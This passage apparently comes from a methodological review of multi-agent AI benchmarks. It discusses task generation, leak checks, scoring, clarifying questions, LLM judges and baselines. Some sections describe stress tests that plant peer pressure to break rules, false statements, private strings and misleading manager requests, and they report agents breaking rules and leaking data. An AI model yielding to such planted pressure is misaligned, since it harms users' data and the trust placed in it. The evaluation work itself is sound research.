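Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, build each scheduling task around a known solution so that it can be solved. Their generator chooses a hidden timetable for the new meetings, then fills the agents' private calendars with errands, leaving enough free slots to keep that timetable possible. A solver then finds the timetable that least disrupts existing commitments, which may be better than the hidden one.

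The solver also supplies a measure of difficulty. If F timetables satisfy the constraints, with M meetings and T time slots, the share that works is

d = F / (T! / (T − M)!).

The benchmark has 5 meetings and 16 slots, so there are 524,160 possible timetables. If 5,000 of them work, then d, the fraction that work, is about 1%. d measures how constrained the timetable is, but two tasks with the same d may need very different amounts of conversation.

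Zou and colleagues note that cost alone can mislead, because a meeting that the agents fail to schedule displaces nothing and so adds no cost. When errands had different costs, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest excess cost of seven models, 0.24, but it scheduled only 77% of its meetings, the second-lowest share. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each missed meeting in one of their comparisons. The solver also has an advantage over any real team, because it sees every calendar and all five meetings at once, while the agents handle the meetings one by one.

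### Tasks written by a language model

Solvers suit tasks about calendars and budgets better than tasks about misleading reports or disputed permissions. Experimenters increasingly have language models write the second kind. *BenchAgents* divides this work into planning, writing, verification and evaluation, with a language-model agent for each. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also divides it into small steps, but uses ordinary code for several of the checks.

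A CLASHarness task, called a round, puts an agent in a simulated workplace with files, message logs and images. Other agents' reports or old records contradict the evidence. In one round about an expense claim, an outdated page gives the total as 850.00 euros, while a receipt scanned four minutes later gives 725.46. The pipeline builds a round like this:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, drafts the instructions, the other agents' messages and the files. The instructions present the competing claims without revealing which is true.
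2. The pipeline fixes the deciding value, such as 725.46, before it produces any images or scoring checks.
3. A program scans the text for leaks of that value.
4. The model plans a solution, and the pipeline runs its commands in an isolated copy of the workplace.
5. Code turns the recorded effects of those commands into scoring checks.
6. After a comparison of instructions and checks, the pipeline renders the images. If the evidence is supposed to be visual, it scans again to confirm that the value appears only in an image.

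In the expense round's 25,526 characters of text, 850.00 appears 14 times and 725.46 does not appear. Fixing the value early ensures that the receipt and the checks agree.

Lai and colleagues list 14 faults that the pipeline has to catch. For example, the model may write a reference solution of only two or three trivial steps, refer to files that don't exist, or require tools that the agent doesn't have. Code repairs simple formatting errors. For other faults, the model gets an error message and redoes the affected step. Ten rounds take about 95 model calls. The 600 rounds come from 20 outlines, with three variants of each outline and ten rounds per variant.

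### What a working reference solution leaves open

Running the solution proves that some series of commands passes every check, but the pipeline had the deciding value when it wrote that solution, while an agent has to find it first. Comparing two versions of the benchmark, Lai and colleagues count 18 rounds in the main version with "unexposed reference strings", apparently text that the solution uses but the agent never sees. If so, up to 3% of the rounds may be impossible to solve except by luck.

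Checks based on one solution can also penalise another reasonable one. In a round about access to billing data, a manager urges the agent to approve a request immediately, but an image shows that two of three approvals don't match. The agent must refuse the premature approval and report that the approvals need to be reconciled first. But two of the eight checks also require it to record and grant an approval for the billing data. Unless the instructions clearly ask for this later step, an agent that refuses and stops there fails the round even though it acted defensibly.

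The leak scan can also miss an answer that can be calculated from a file's contents. For example, a file with the net amount, 678.00, and the 7% tax rate would give away the answer, 725.46, without containing it. Withholding the images is a better test. Without them, Claude Opus 5 passed 18 of the 346 rounds that require visual evidence (5.2%), compared with 25.4% when it could see them. The images clearly matter, but in those 18 rounds the agent may have found the answer elsewhere or guessed it, or the checks may not have depended on the answer.

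### Results on 600 rounds

The step limit can change which model ranks first. In the main comparison of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 28.7%, but it could take up to 40 steps per round while the others could take 20. The best result with 20 steps was about 25%, by Opus 5, which reached 27.0% with 40. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested separately with different limits, passed 12.8% with 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60.

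In CLASHarness, a round counts as passed only if the agent passes every required check. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8% of the checks in an average round. The benchmark has no conflict-free versions of its rounds, so the low pass rates don't show how much of the difficulty comes from conflict and how much from long office tasks with many requirements.

Lai and colleagues also compared rounds designed to make agents resolve a conflict, for example by reversing a change or releasing a lock, with rounds that only required them to investigate one. Across 12 outlines, agents passed 11.0% of the resolution rounds and 28.1% of the investigation rounds. In the other eight outlines, where the design rule had no effect, agents passed 20.4% and 19.3% of the rounds at the same positions in the series. After adjusting for this difference, the pass rate was 18.2 percentage points lower for resolution rounds (p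 = 0.052).

Lai and colleagues describe this as a gap between spotting a conflict and resolving it, but the instructions already tell agents about the contradiction, so spotting it is not really part of the test. The two groups also consist of different rounds. The planned change to the system appeared in only 41.7% of the rounds meant to require a resolution, compared with 25.7% of the others. Lai and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative. A cleaner comparison would ask agents to report a conflict in one version of a task and repair the same conflict in the other.

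### The same outlines with another generator

Lai and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write another 600 rounds from the same 20 outlines to test how much the generator mattered. The reference solutions averaged 12.5 steps, compared with 10.3 in the original set. Solution lengths in matching rounds had a correlation of only 0.186, so the length in one set explains about 3.5% of the variation in the other. Lai and colleagues use solution length to classify rounds as easy or hard, but a round that is short with one generator is not reliably short with the other.

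The seven models tested on both sets ranked in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96), and neither generator's own model gained an obvious advantage. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the models' scores are far apart, and here they ranged from 3.0% to 25.2% on the original set. Opus 5's pass rate fell to 19.2% on the new set, even though it had 30 steps instead of 20. Changing the generator seems to leave the ranking mostly intact, but it does change the absolute pass rate.

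### One live agent and a record of the others

CLASHarness runs only the agent under test. The other agents exist as message logs and workplace traces that the pipeline wrote in advance, so CLASHarness tests how a single agent handles other agents' reports.

An advantage of recorded messages is that every model faces the same misleading claim. In a live team, one model might prompt a correction by asking its partner a good question, while another might never receive the false report. But a recorded partner can't correct its mistake, defend it or spread it further. The tested models failed at least 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing over a task. A live partner waiting for the lock might have asked for it, or might have broken it and caused more damage.

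The situations in these tasks are multi-agent, but the system under test is not. CalBench, by contrast, has five live agents, each with its own calendar. A live version of the expense round could give one agent the outdated page and another the receipt, but the experimenter would have to check the task again with those agents.

### Checks before testing a team

Evaluators should check a few things before using a task set to judge a team, starting with whether an agent can solve each task from the information the team will receive. A planted solution or a solver can prove that a good result exists, and a single agent given all the facts can show that current models can find it. If no model passes a task, evaluators should look for a fault in the task before calling it hard.

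The task should also be unsolvable, or solvable only by guessing, when no agent has the withheld fact. The lunch order with divided information fails this test. Its checking program accepts any order with at least 8 vegetarian meals, so an agent that orders 30 passes without hearing from its partner. Requiring exactly 8 would prevent this. The trials that Pu and colleagues ran on each LHAW variant serve a similar purpose.

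The experimenter can check for leaks by scanning instructions, files, tool descriptions and other agents' messages for the answer, including the answer in other formats and numbers that add up to it. Running the task without the key evidence may reveal leaks that the scan missed. The transcript of any run that passes without this evidence is worth reading.

The scoring rule needs testing on more than the reference solution. One person, without seeing the checks, can write down which outcomes are acceptable, and another can try several good and bad solutions. Useful test cases include a cautious refusal, a different order of steps and an agent that does nothing. If two reasonable readings of the instructions lead to different scores, the experimenter should change the instructions or accept both outcomes, unless the ambiguity is deliberate and the agents can resolve it by asking.

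People should then review a random sample, because the generator and the automatic checker may contain the same mistake. If they find no faults in n independently drawn tasks, the fault rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Sixty clean tasks would put it below 5%, which could still mean almost 30 faulty tasks in a set of 600. Tasks from the same outline may share a fault, so the sample should cover all the outlines. Reviewers should also read the tasks that every model failed, but count those separately because they are not a random sample.

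## Scoring outcomes, conduct and requests for clarification

In the lunch order, a team that orders 29 of the 30 meals fails the check, just like a team that orders nothing. A partial score gives credit for each condition the result meets, so it distinguishes the two teams.

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, where teams of 3 to 20 agents have different skills and equipment. Teams running Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks and met 71.5% of the conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini had almost equal partial scores, 62.7% and 62.6%, but completed 45.0% and 36.0% of the tasks. Partial scores can also reward inactivity, because some tasks include the condition that all agents are still alive, which a team may satisfy by staying where it started.

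Other tasks have better and worse results rather than a list of conditions. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, score some data-science tasks by where the agent's result p falls between a baseline b and the best known result g:

score = (p − b) / (g − b), or 0 if this is negative.

If the baseline classifies 60% of cases correctly, the best known model 90% and the agent's model 75%, the score is 0.5, because the agent's model closes half the gap between the other two. The best known result may not be the best possible, so the same work will score lower if someone improves on that result. An exact solver avoids this problem because it finds the best possible result.

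### Who gets what

A team's total hides how the benefit is spread among its users. Jain's index, which the computer scientist Raj Jain and two colleagues proposed in 1984 for shared computer systems, measures evenness. If x is the benefit to each of n users, the index is

(Σx)² / (n Σx²).

It is 1 when all users benefit equally and 1/n when one user gets everything. Suppose two teams each serve four users, and x is the share of a user's request that the team fulfils:

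| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Average | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Team B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

For team A, the index is 3.2² / (4 × 3.04) = 0.84. Team A scores higher on total value and team B on evenness, so the ranking depends on which measure the experimenter considers more important. Evenness is not enough by itself, because a team that fulfils only 10% of each request also has an index of 1.

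The index also depends on what x measures. In the group dinner with a $92 limit, one colleague wanted only two cheap side dishes. If the team spent $30, $30, $26 and $6 on the four people, the index for money would be 0.84, even though everyone might have got exactly what they asked for.

An uneven result is sometimes the right one. In the token-budget scenario, a plan that finishes all of Nadia's urgent jobs, half of Viktor's and none of the other users' has an index of 0.45 but is still a sensible use of the budget. Experimenters should therefore report the total, the index and the result of the worst-off user, and treat evenness as a goal only when the users have equal claims.

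### Four ways to fail behind a good result

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that an outcome score can miss. Three agents prepare the settings for a software release. The first passes on the name of a verified software package, the second names a different package, and the third writes a complete settings file that omits the verified package but would still pass a validity test.

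Their benchmark has 900 tasks from software engineering, operations and data engineering. In each task, they add something to the agents' contexts to provoke one of four failures. The table includes results for two of the four models they tested.

| Failure | What the experimenter plants | What the score counts | Qwen-3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule wears away | A firm rule for one agent, then messages from others that invite it to break the rule | Turns that break the rule | 0.9% | 10.1% |
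| Information gets lost | An identifier that the agents should pass on | How far it gets through the team (higher is better) | 94.0% | 62.6% |
| A false belief spreads | A false statement in one agent's context | Later replies that endorse it or rely on it | 20.7% | 40.3% |
| Private data leaks | Private strings in a first task | Strings that reappear in a second task | 4.7% | 4.9% |

No model was best on every measure. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rates of false beliefs (17.7%) and leaks (2.6%), but it lost more identifiers than Qwen. The differences in leakage were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All four models are small or old, so the profiles are more useful as an illustration than as a guide to current agents.

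Mazumder and colleagues also tested whether the scores respond to what they are supposed to measure. Agents broke rules more often under stronger peer pressure and spread false statements more often when the statements were more plausible. The evidence for the leakage score is weaker, because its correlation with provocation strength was only 0.15 and could be zero. The researchers did not test whether any of the four scores predicts success at the task.

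### Actions that contributed to success

AgentWorld scores conduct by the share of a team's actions that contributed to the result. A language model works backwards from the action that completed the task, identifying at each round which earlier actions made the later ones possible. In one task, a lumberjack handed over logs that other agents needed for crafting, and 12 of the team's 27 actions counted as contributing, giving a score of 0.44.

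Shu and colleagues set the score to 0 for every failed task, and this strongly affects the averages:

| Model | Tasks completed | Contributing share, all tasks | Contributing share, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 0.125 | about 0.625 |

The last figure for DeepSeek is 0.125 divided by its success rate. DeepSeek's low score in the middle column comes mostly from failing 80% of the tasks. When its teams succeeded, their share of useful actions was about the same as Gemini's. Shu and colleagues, however, conclude from the middle column that less than a third of all actions contributed to success, even with the best model, and that DeepSeek's agents wasted almost 88% of theirs.

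Gemini and Claude Haiku swap places in the ranking when only completed tasks count. But the two models completed different sets of tasks, and Claude Haiku may have completed easier ones, so comparing them on the tasks that both completed would be fairer. Even then, the measure can undervalue precautions, such as checking on a partner who turns out to need no help.

### Asking when it is necessary, and only then

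Asking the user a question is useful when information is missing but a nuisance otherwise. An evaluation should therefore measure separately how often agents ask on incomplete or ambiguous tasks and how often they ask on complete ones.

Stoisser and colleagues measured both with pairs of data-science tasks. In 51 pairs, the ambiguous version hides which quantity the agent has to predict. In one of these, the original task is to predict the number of bicycle rentals. The ambiguous version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asks the agent to predict the "value". In another 61 pairs, the ambiguous version hides the metric used for scoring.

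When the agents could not ask for clarification, they predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs, depending on the model. Random guessing would do about as well, since the text gives no reason to prefer either column. More tellingly, at most 4% of the final answers presented the choice of column as an assumption that the user could change.

In a further test, the agents could ask one question before they began modelling, and another language model answered it truthfully. One prompt simply allowed a question. A stricter prompt told agents to ask only if they could not solve the task otherwise, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The table gives the share of tasks on which agents asked:

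| Model and hidden information | Question allowed: ambiguous | Question allowed: complete | Strict prompt: ambiguous | Strict prompt: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, quantity | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, quantity | 94% | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, metric | 100% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, metric | 100% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, metric | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

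Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification on every task with a hidden metric, but it also asked on every complete task, so its questions are no evidence that it noticed the ambiguity. Its results would look perfect if only the tasks with a hidden metric were counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro could clearly tell the two versions of the tasks apart.

Stoisser and colleagues combine the two rates into one score. If A is the rate on ambiguous tasks and F the rate on complete tasks, the score is

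2A(1 − F) / (A + 1 − F).

An agent that always asks for clarification scores 0, as does one that never asks. But an agent that asks at random half the time scores 0.5, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with a hidden quantity and the strict prompt (0.49), even though GPT-5.4 asked eight times as often on ambiguous tasks as on complete ones. The separate rates of asking on ambiguous and complete tasks are more informative than this score.

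### The simulated user and the value of a question

To test whether clarifying questions help, LHAW removes parts of clear instructions and has GPT-4.1 answer the agent's questions as a simulated user. Pu and colleagues give GPT-4.1 the original instruction, the incomplete version and a list of what is missing, and tell it to supply only details from the original. If an agent asks about anything else, the simulated user in one of the benchmarks replies that it isn't sure or can't remember.

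The agents' prompt also warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to ask the user for it. The measured rates of asking may therefore be much higher than they would be without such a strong hint.

Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in score by the number of questions the model asked. On 100 incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks with three runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 39% to 71% and asked 186 questions, so the gain per question was 32 / 186 = 0.17 percentage points. GPT-5.2 also improved by 32 points, from 42% to 74%, but gained only 0.07 points per question because it asked more than twice as many questions.

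Gain per question favours agents that ask rarely. On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model, 0.24, but its success rate rose by only 4.8 points. An agent can also improve its ratio by putting several questions in one message.

Some of the gain may not come from asking questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked any, but its average progress was 7 points higher in the runs where it could. Random variation or the change of prompt could explain this, and either could also have affected the other models' gains.

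A fixed penalty per question would be more useful than a ratio of progress gained to questions asked. In another LHAW experiment, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when its prompt described a busy executive and 266 when it described a supervisor waiting to help. Average progress rose by 16.7 points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor. The executive prompt had the better ratio, at 0.13 points per question compared with 0.09 or 0.10, but the 142 additional questions to the supervisor brought another 8.9 points, or 0.06 each. Those questions were worth asking if an interruption warrants a penalty of less than 0.06 points.

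### Estimating the value of an unanswered question

In AM-Bench, nobody answers the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimate what an answer would have been worth, using runs in which the same model and harness attempted the complete version of the task. The estimate for each run is

(1 − C)J + CF.

A run scores 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent asked for clarification, the success rate of the three matching runs with complete information replaces that score. For example, if the agent asked and the run failed, but two of the three matching runs succeeded, the score changes from 0 to 0.67.

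When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the estimate raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. Using only averages in the formula, with a 76.5% success rate on complete tasks, would give 0.682 × 12.5% + 0.318 × 76.5% = 32.9%. The correct figure is higher because agents tended to ask in runs that failed and on tasks they could usually complete with full information.

Huang and colleagues' estimate assumes that any question recovers all the missing information, and that the agent then performs as if it had known everything from the start. An agent that asks about the file format when the goal is missing gets full credit. The estimate also leaves out the burden of asking and any rule that the agent broke before it asked. In LHAW, where the agents did get answers, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47% to 78% on MCP-Atlas but did not return to its original 100%. The estimate therefore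 probably overstates the benefit of the questions that agents asked, though it excludes the questions they might have asked with more encouragement.

The estimate is still useful for comparing kinds of missing information. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the estimated gain was 3.2 points. Agents usually had no sign that a rule was missing, whereas a missing goal is hard to overlook. The rate of asking also varied by harness, averaging 26.6% of underspecified runs in NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

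### Questions between agents

In a team, the person or agent who can answer is not always the user. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 execution logs for errors in the messages that agents pass to each other. They sorted the errors into four types, which the lunch order can illustrate:

- **Missing data (29.1%):** the first agent forgets to mention the 8 vegetarians.
- **Unclear reference (27.3%):** "the caterer" means one company to the sender and another to the recipient.
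- **Corrupted information (36.8%):** an agent adds up the prices wrongly and the next one relies on the total.
- **Wrong skills (6.8%):** an agent gets the job of placing the order but has no access to the ordering system.

Their system, AgentAsk, adds a module that reads each message as it passes between agents. The module decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. During training, it gains a point if a question leaves nothing more to clarify and loses a point if another question is necessary. Training also penalizes the module for frequent questions and rewards it for the team's final result. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy improved by up to 4.69% on five benchmarks, with less than 10% extra time and cost.

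The reward for a single question does not depend on whether the answer was true. If a partner confidently gives the wrong number of vegetarians, there may be nothing more to clarify, and the mistake would show only in the final result. The module also receives no immediate penalty for failing to ask a necessary question.

Question rates used for single agents need adapting for teams. In the lunch order with divided information, the second agent doesn't need to ask if the first volunteers the number of vegetarians, so a low question rate may reflect good teamwork. The experimenter should therefore record who received each question and whether the information was volunteered.

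Unnecessary questions also add up across agents, so the team's rate matters more to the user than each agent's rate. If each of four agents independently asks the user an unnecessary question in 10% of fully specified tasks, the user gets at least one in 34% of them.

### Failing an agent for a rule it never received

When constraints were missing in AM-Bench, no run counted as a success, because the original rules still applied.

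There is a reasonable case for holding all versions to the same standard. If an agent reads a user's passwords, the user is just as badly off whether or not anyone told the agent not to. People also expect a competent assistant to take some precautions without being told, and to ask before opening something sensitive. Using the same standard also shows how much the user loses when the instruction is incomplete.

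One objection to this score is that an agent can't obey a rule it has no way of knowing. In the meeting-scheduling task, the altered version invited agents to use the forbidden material, and the tool's description no longer warned that the tool exposed credentials. Agents almost always followed the rules when they had them, so the violations are weak evidence that they are unwilling to obey. Training agents to do well on this score might also make them ask permission for everything.

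Both arguments are sound, but the first is about harm to the user and the second is about the agent's fault, so an evaluation should score harm and fault separately. The broken rule can count against the outcome in every case, but it should count against the agent only if the agent could have discovered the rule, or if people who read the same text would expect it to apply. An experimenter can test the second condition by showing the altered instructions and tool descriptions to people who haven't seen the originals.

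Stoisser and colleagues take a similar view of ambiguous goals. They score against the original target but do not regard it as the only correct reading. In their view, the agent errs when it chooses one reading without asking or telling the user. This standard is fair only if the agent has some way to ask or to state its assumption.

Teams are harder to score because one agent may know a rule that another doesn't. If the first agent doesn't tell the second that the office forbids deliveries after noon, and the second arranges one for one o'clock, it is fair to fail the team, but the second agent did nothing wrong.

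### Language models as judges

A program can check whether a private string has leaked or whether an order contains 30 meals. Deciding whether a reply relies on a false statement, or whether an earlier action made a later one possible, usually requires judgement. Researchers often give this work to a language model and report how well its labels agree with another rater's.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

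κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In AgentWorld, a person and GPT-4.1 gave the same label to 69 of 84 actions, or 82%. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so κ is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed about equally well, with a κ of 0.66 over 7,298 decisions.

Shu and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the question is well defined, but the two comparisons support different conclusions. Agreement between models shows that the result does not depend much on the choice of judge. The labels could still be wrong, because two models may share a mistake, such as giving credit to any action that an agent described as important. Detecting a shared mistake of this kind requires human labels.

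The human evidence in AgentWorld is also limited. The 82% is based on 84 judgements, so its margin of error is at least 8 percentage points either way, and probably more because the actions came from only 11 tasks. One person labelled the actions, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed.

Human labels are stronger evidence when the labeler hasn't seen the judge's answer. In Ambig-DS, five calls to the same judge agreed with a κ of 0.78, which measures only the judge's consistency with itself. Judges from two companies agreed with a κ of 0.74. A person then checked the majority labels and changed 5.9% of them, but people who see a proposed label may be inclined to accept it.

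High overall agreement can hide serious errors when a failure is rare. Suppose agents break a rule in 10 of 1,000 turns, and a judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will report about 60 violations, about 50 of them false, even though it labels 95% of the turns correctly. The judges in AgentCollabBench agreed with people on 84% to 89% of labels, with a κ of at least 0.69. Without separate rates for missed violations and false alarms, readers can't tell from these figures whether a rate as low as Qwen's 0.9% is accurate.

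A judge may also make more mistakes with one kind of run than another. A team's transcript contains messages, repeated plans and disagreements, while a single agent's transcript may contain none of these. If the judge mistakes some ordinary disagreements for failures, the team will look worse than it is. People should therefore label a random sample of runs from each condition without knowing the judge's answers, and the experimenter should use those labels to calculate the judge's error rates separately for teams and single agents.

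## The baselines that make a team's score interpretable

A team that scores 60% may have coordinated badly, or the task may be too hard for any current agent. Baseline scores on the same scenarios can help distinguish between these explanations. The table uses invented numbers for a lunch order, and each score is a percentage of the best possible order's value. The team's agents hold different facts and have partly conflicting goals, but they can exchange messages. The team scores 60%.

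| Baseline | Score | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the information | 85 | What does dividing the work cost? | 85 − 60 = 25 points |
| One agent with part of the information | 30 | What does ignorance cost? | 85 − 30 = 55 points |
| Team that can't send messages | 45 | What are the messages worth? | 60 − 45 = 15 points |
| Team with one shared goal | 70 | What does conflict cost? | 70 − 60 = 10 points |
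| Simple rule: always pick the cheapest caterer | 50 | Does the task need a language model? | The team adds 10 points |
| Exact optimum | 100 | How much room is left? | 40 points for the team, 15 for the single agent |

The differences overlap, so adding them up would count the 10 points for conflict twice. The 25 points for dividing the work already include them, because a single agent has no rival.

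The agent with partial information helps detect tasks that don't need a team. If it had scored 60, the team's messages might have contributed nothing. *TeamBench* (2026) describes a similar problem. Many frameworks assign roles only through prompts, so one agent can take over every role, and the team's score may then reflect only that agent's work. The benchmark therefore enforces separate roles.

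### One agent with everything

The coordination gap is the score of a single-agent baseline minus the team's score on the same scenarios. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured it on 32 kinds of puzzle with 11 models. They used the same three conditions as Davidson and colleagues did in their maze experiment. Each model had 50 runs per puzzle and condition, and the average scores, out of 1, were:

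| Puzzles | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Merging the views lowered the score by at most 0.05. Going from one agent to two lowered it by between 0.10 and 0.27, which is 80% to 86% of the whole gap.

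Because a pair can correct itself during the conversation, Sun and colleagues let the single agent revise its answer once. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.046 and hardly changed GPT-5's or GPT-4o-mini's. A pair could still have up to 50 exchanges, so the budgets were unequal.

Mixed teams have several possible baselines. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone, 0.93 with a copy of itself and 0.71 to 0.76 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, depending on who spoke first. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. The mixed pair did better than the average of the two same-model pairs (0.64) but worse than GPT-5 alone.

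*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 programming tasks. Each task requires adding two features to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. In a pair, each agent adds one feature in its own copy of the software, then a program merges the two results and runs the tests for both features. In the baseline, one agent adds both. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate, although each member of a pair could take as many actions as the single agent.

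Unlike the single agent, the members of the pair see only their own feature's description, can't see each other's code and depend on a merge at the end. A different harness can change the result considerably. On 47 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising agents, reports 26 successes for a single agent, 13 for CooperBench's own pair and 28 for Relic's pair. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but the rise from 13 to 28 suggests that much of the gap between CooperBench's pair and the single agent came from the way the pair worked rather than from the model.

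A low single-agent score also limits how large the gap can be. If one agent solves 10% of the tasks, a team that solves none is only 10 points behind. Two weaker Qwen models had small gaps in CooperBench, but they also had low scores alone. The same limit affects Khatua and colleagues' finding that the gap is largest on tasks of medium difficulty. They rated difficulty by how often single agents failed, so single agents solved almost none of the hardest tasks and teams could not fall far behind them.

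On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, as the benchmark's design suggests, some of this drop would occur without any coordination problem. If features succeed independently, the 68.6% rate for two agents implies that each feature works about 83% of the time, so three features would all work 57% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The observed rates are lower, so coordination probably got worse, but by less than the overall drop suggests.

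### What the messages add

Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs of agents without the messaging tool, and their success rate was not significantly different from that of pairs with it. Agents with the tool spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, so the agents used them to avoid editing the same lines. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Comparing pairs with and without the tool only on merge conflicts would have made the messages look more useful than they were.

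Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations. In one design, the agents worked separately without communicating, and a final step joined their answers. In another, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. The table gives average success for five of their six benchmarks. Two figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Team with a lead |
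|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

On the financial tasks, the team with a lead gained 28 points over the single agent, but separate agents gained about 20, so most of the improvement didn't depend on communication during the work. In web research, the lead and its messages only made up for what the team had lost by splitting the task. The separate agents might have done better if the final step had compared their answers or taken a vote instead of just joining them.

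Messages also give an agent more text to process, which might change its answer even if the content is useless. A placebo, such as messages with mismatched content, can test for this. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran debates on hidden-profile tasks. The debates scored higher than a pool of separate answers that used less compute, and this comparison alone would have made debate look successful. But they scored lower than the mismatched placebo and lower than a random choice among the four options.

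### A rule that beat two of the teams

Comparing a team's score with that of a simple rule or random choice shows whether the task needs a language model. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, from November 2026, provides a good example, in which two to six simulated robots move on a grid and each must reach a different target. The score is the number of steps until the last robot arrives. A "goal conflict" here usually means that two robots have chosen the same target. All the robots share one payoff, so they have no opposing interests.

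An exhaustive search found the best assignment for each of 100 maps, with an average of 13.17 steps. A greedy rule, which sends each robot to the nearest target and settles disputes in favor of the lowest-numbered robot, averaged 16.11 steps. Seven language models each had five trials per map. Teams running the two Gemma 4 models needed about 13.8 steps, close to the optimum. Teams running Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B needed 17.07 and 17.36 steps, more than the greedy rule.

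To help locate the weakness, another baseline kept each model's initial ranking of the targets but gave every disputed target to the lowest-numbered robot. With Llama 3.1 8B's rankings, this took 18.26 steps. The model's own decisions about disputes therefore saved almost a step, but its rankings were about two steps worse than choosing the nearest target.

These averages leave out trials that did not finish within 100 steps. The greedy rule had 10 such trials, Llama 3.2 3B had 4 and Llama 3.1 8B had none. If each had 500 trials and an unfinished trial counts as 100 steps, the averages become 17.8 steps for the greedy rule and 17.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B stays at 17.4. The greedy rule then loses its advantage in average steps, although it found an optimal result in 205 trials, compared with 135 and 152 for the two Llama models.

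### The extra harm to a team

Ambiguity and conflict hurt single agents too, so a drop in the team's score doesn't show that teams are especially vulnerable. The extra harm to the team is

(team clear − team impaired) − (single clear − single impaired).

"Clear" is the score with complete instructions and compatible goals, and "impaired" is the score after the experimenter adds ambiguity, withholds information or sets the goals against each other. A positive result means the team lost more points than the single agent. In a test of conflict, the single agent must receive the same conflicting requests as the team.

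Suppose that an ambiguous budget has these effects on the lunch order:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% |
| Team | 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |

The extra harm is 25 − 30 = −5 points, so ambiguity seems to have hurt the team slightly less, and the coordination gap shrank from 40 points to 35. But the team lost half of its successes and the single agent only a third, so comparing ratios gives the opposite conclusion.

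The better measure depends on how ambiguity causes failures. Suppose it makes a third of otherwise successful runs fail, for teams and single agents alike. The single agent then loses 30 points and the team about 17, so the formula gives −13 even though ambiguity had the same effect on both. A ratio correctly shows the effect as equal, but points are more useful to someone who wants to know how many more orders will go wrong.

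Ratios have weaknesses too. A team that falls from 4% to 2% has also lost half of its successes, but the change may be due to chance. Comparing failures can also lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing successes. In the table, the single agent's failures quadruple from 10% to 40%, while the team's rise only from 50% to 75%, even though the team loses a larger share of its successes. In the Python experiment from the first section, the pair and the single agent lost almost the same number of points, but the pair started from a much lower score.

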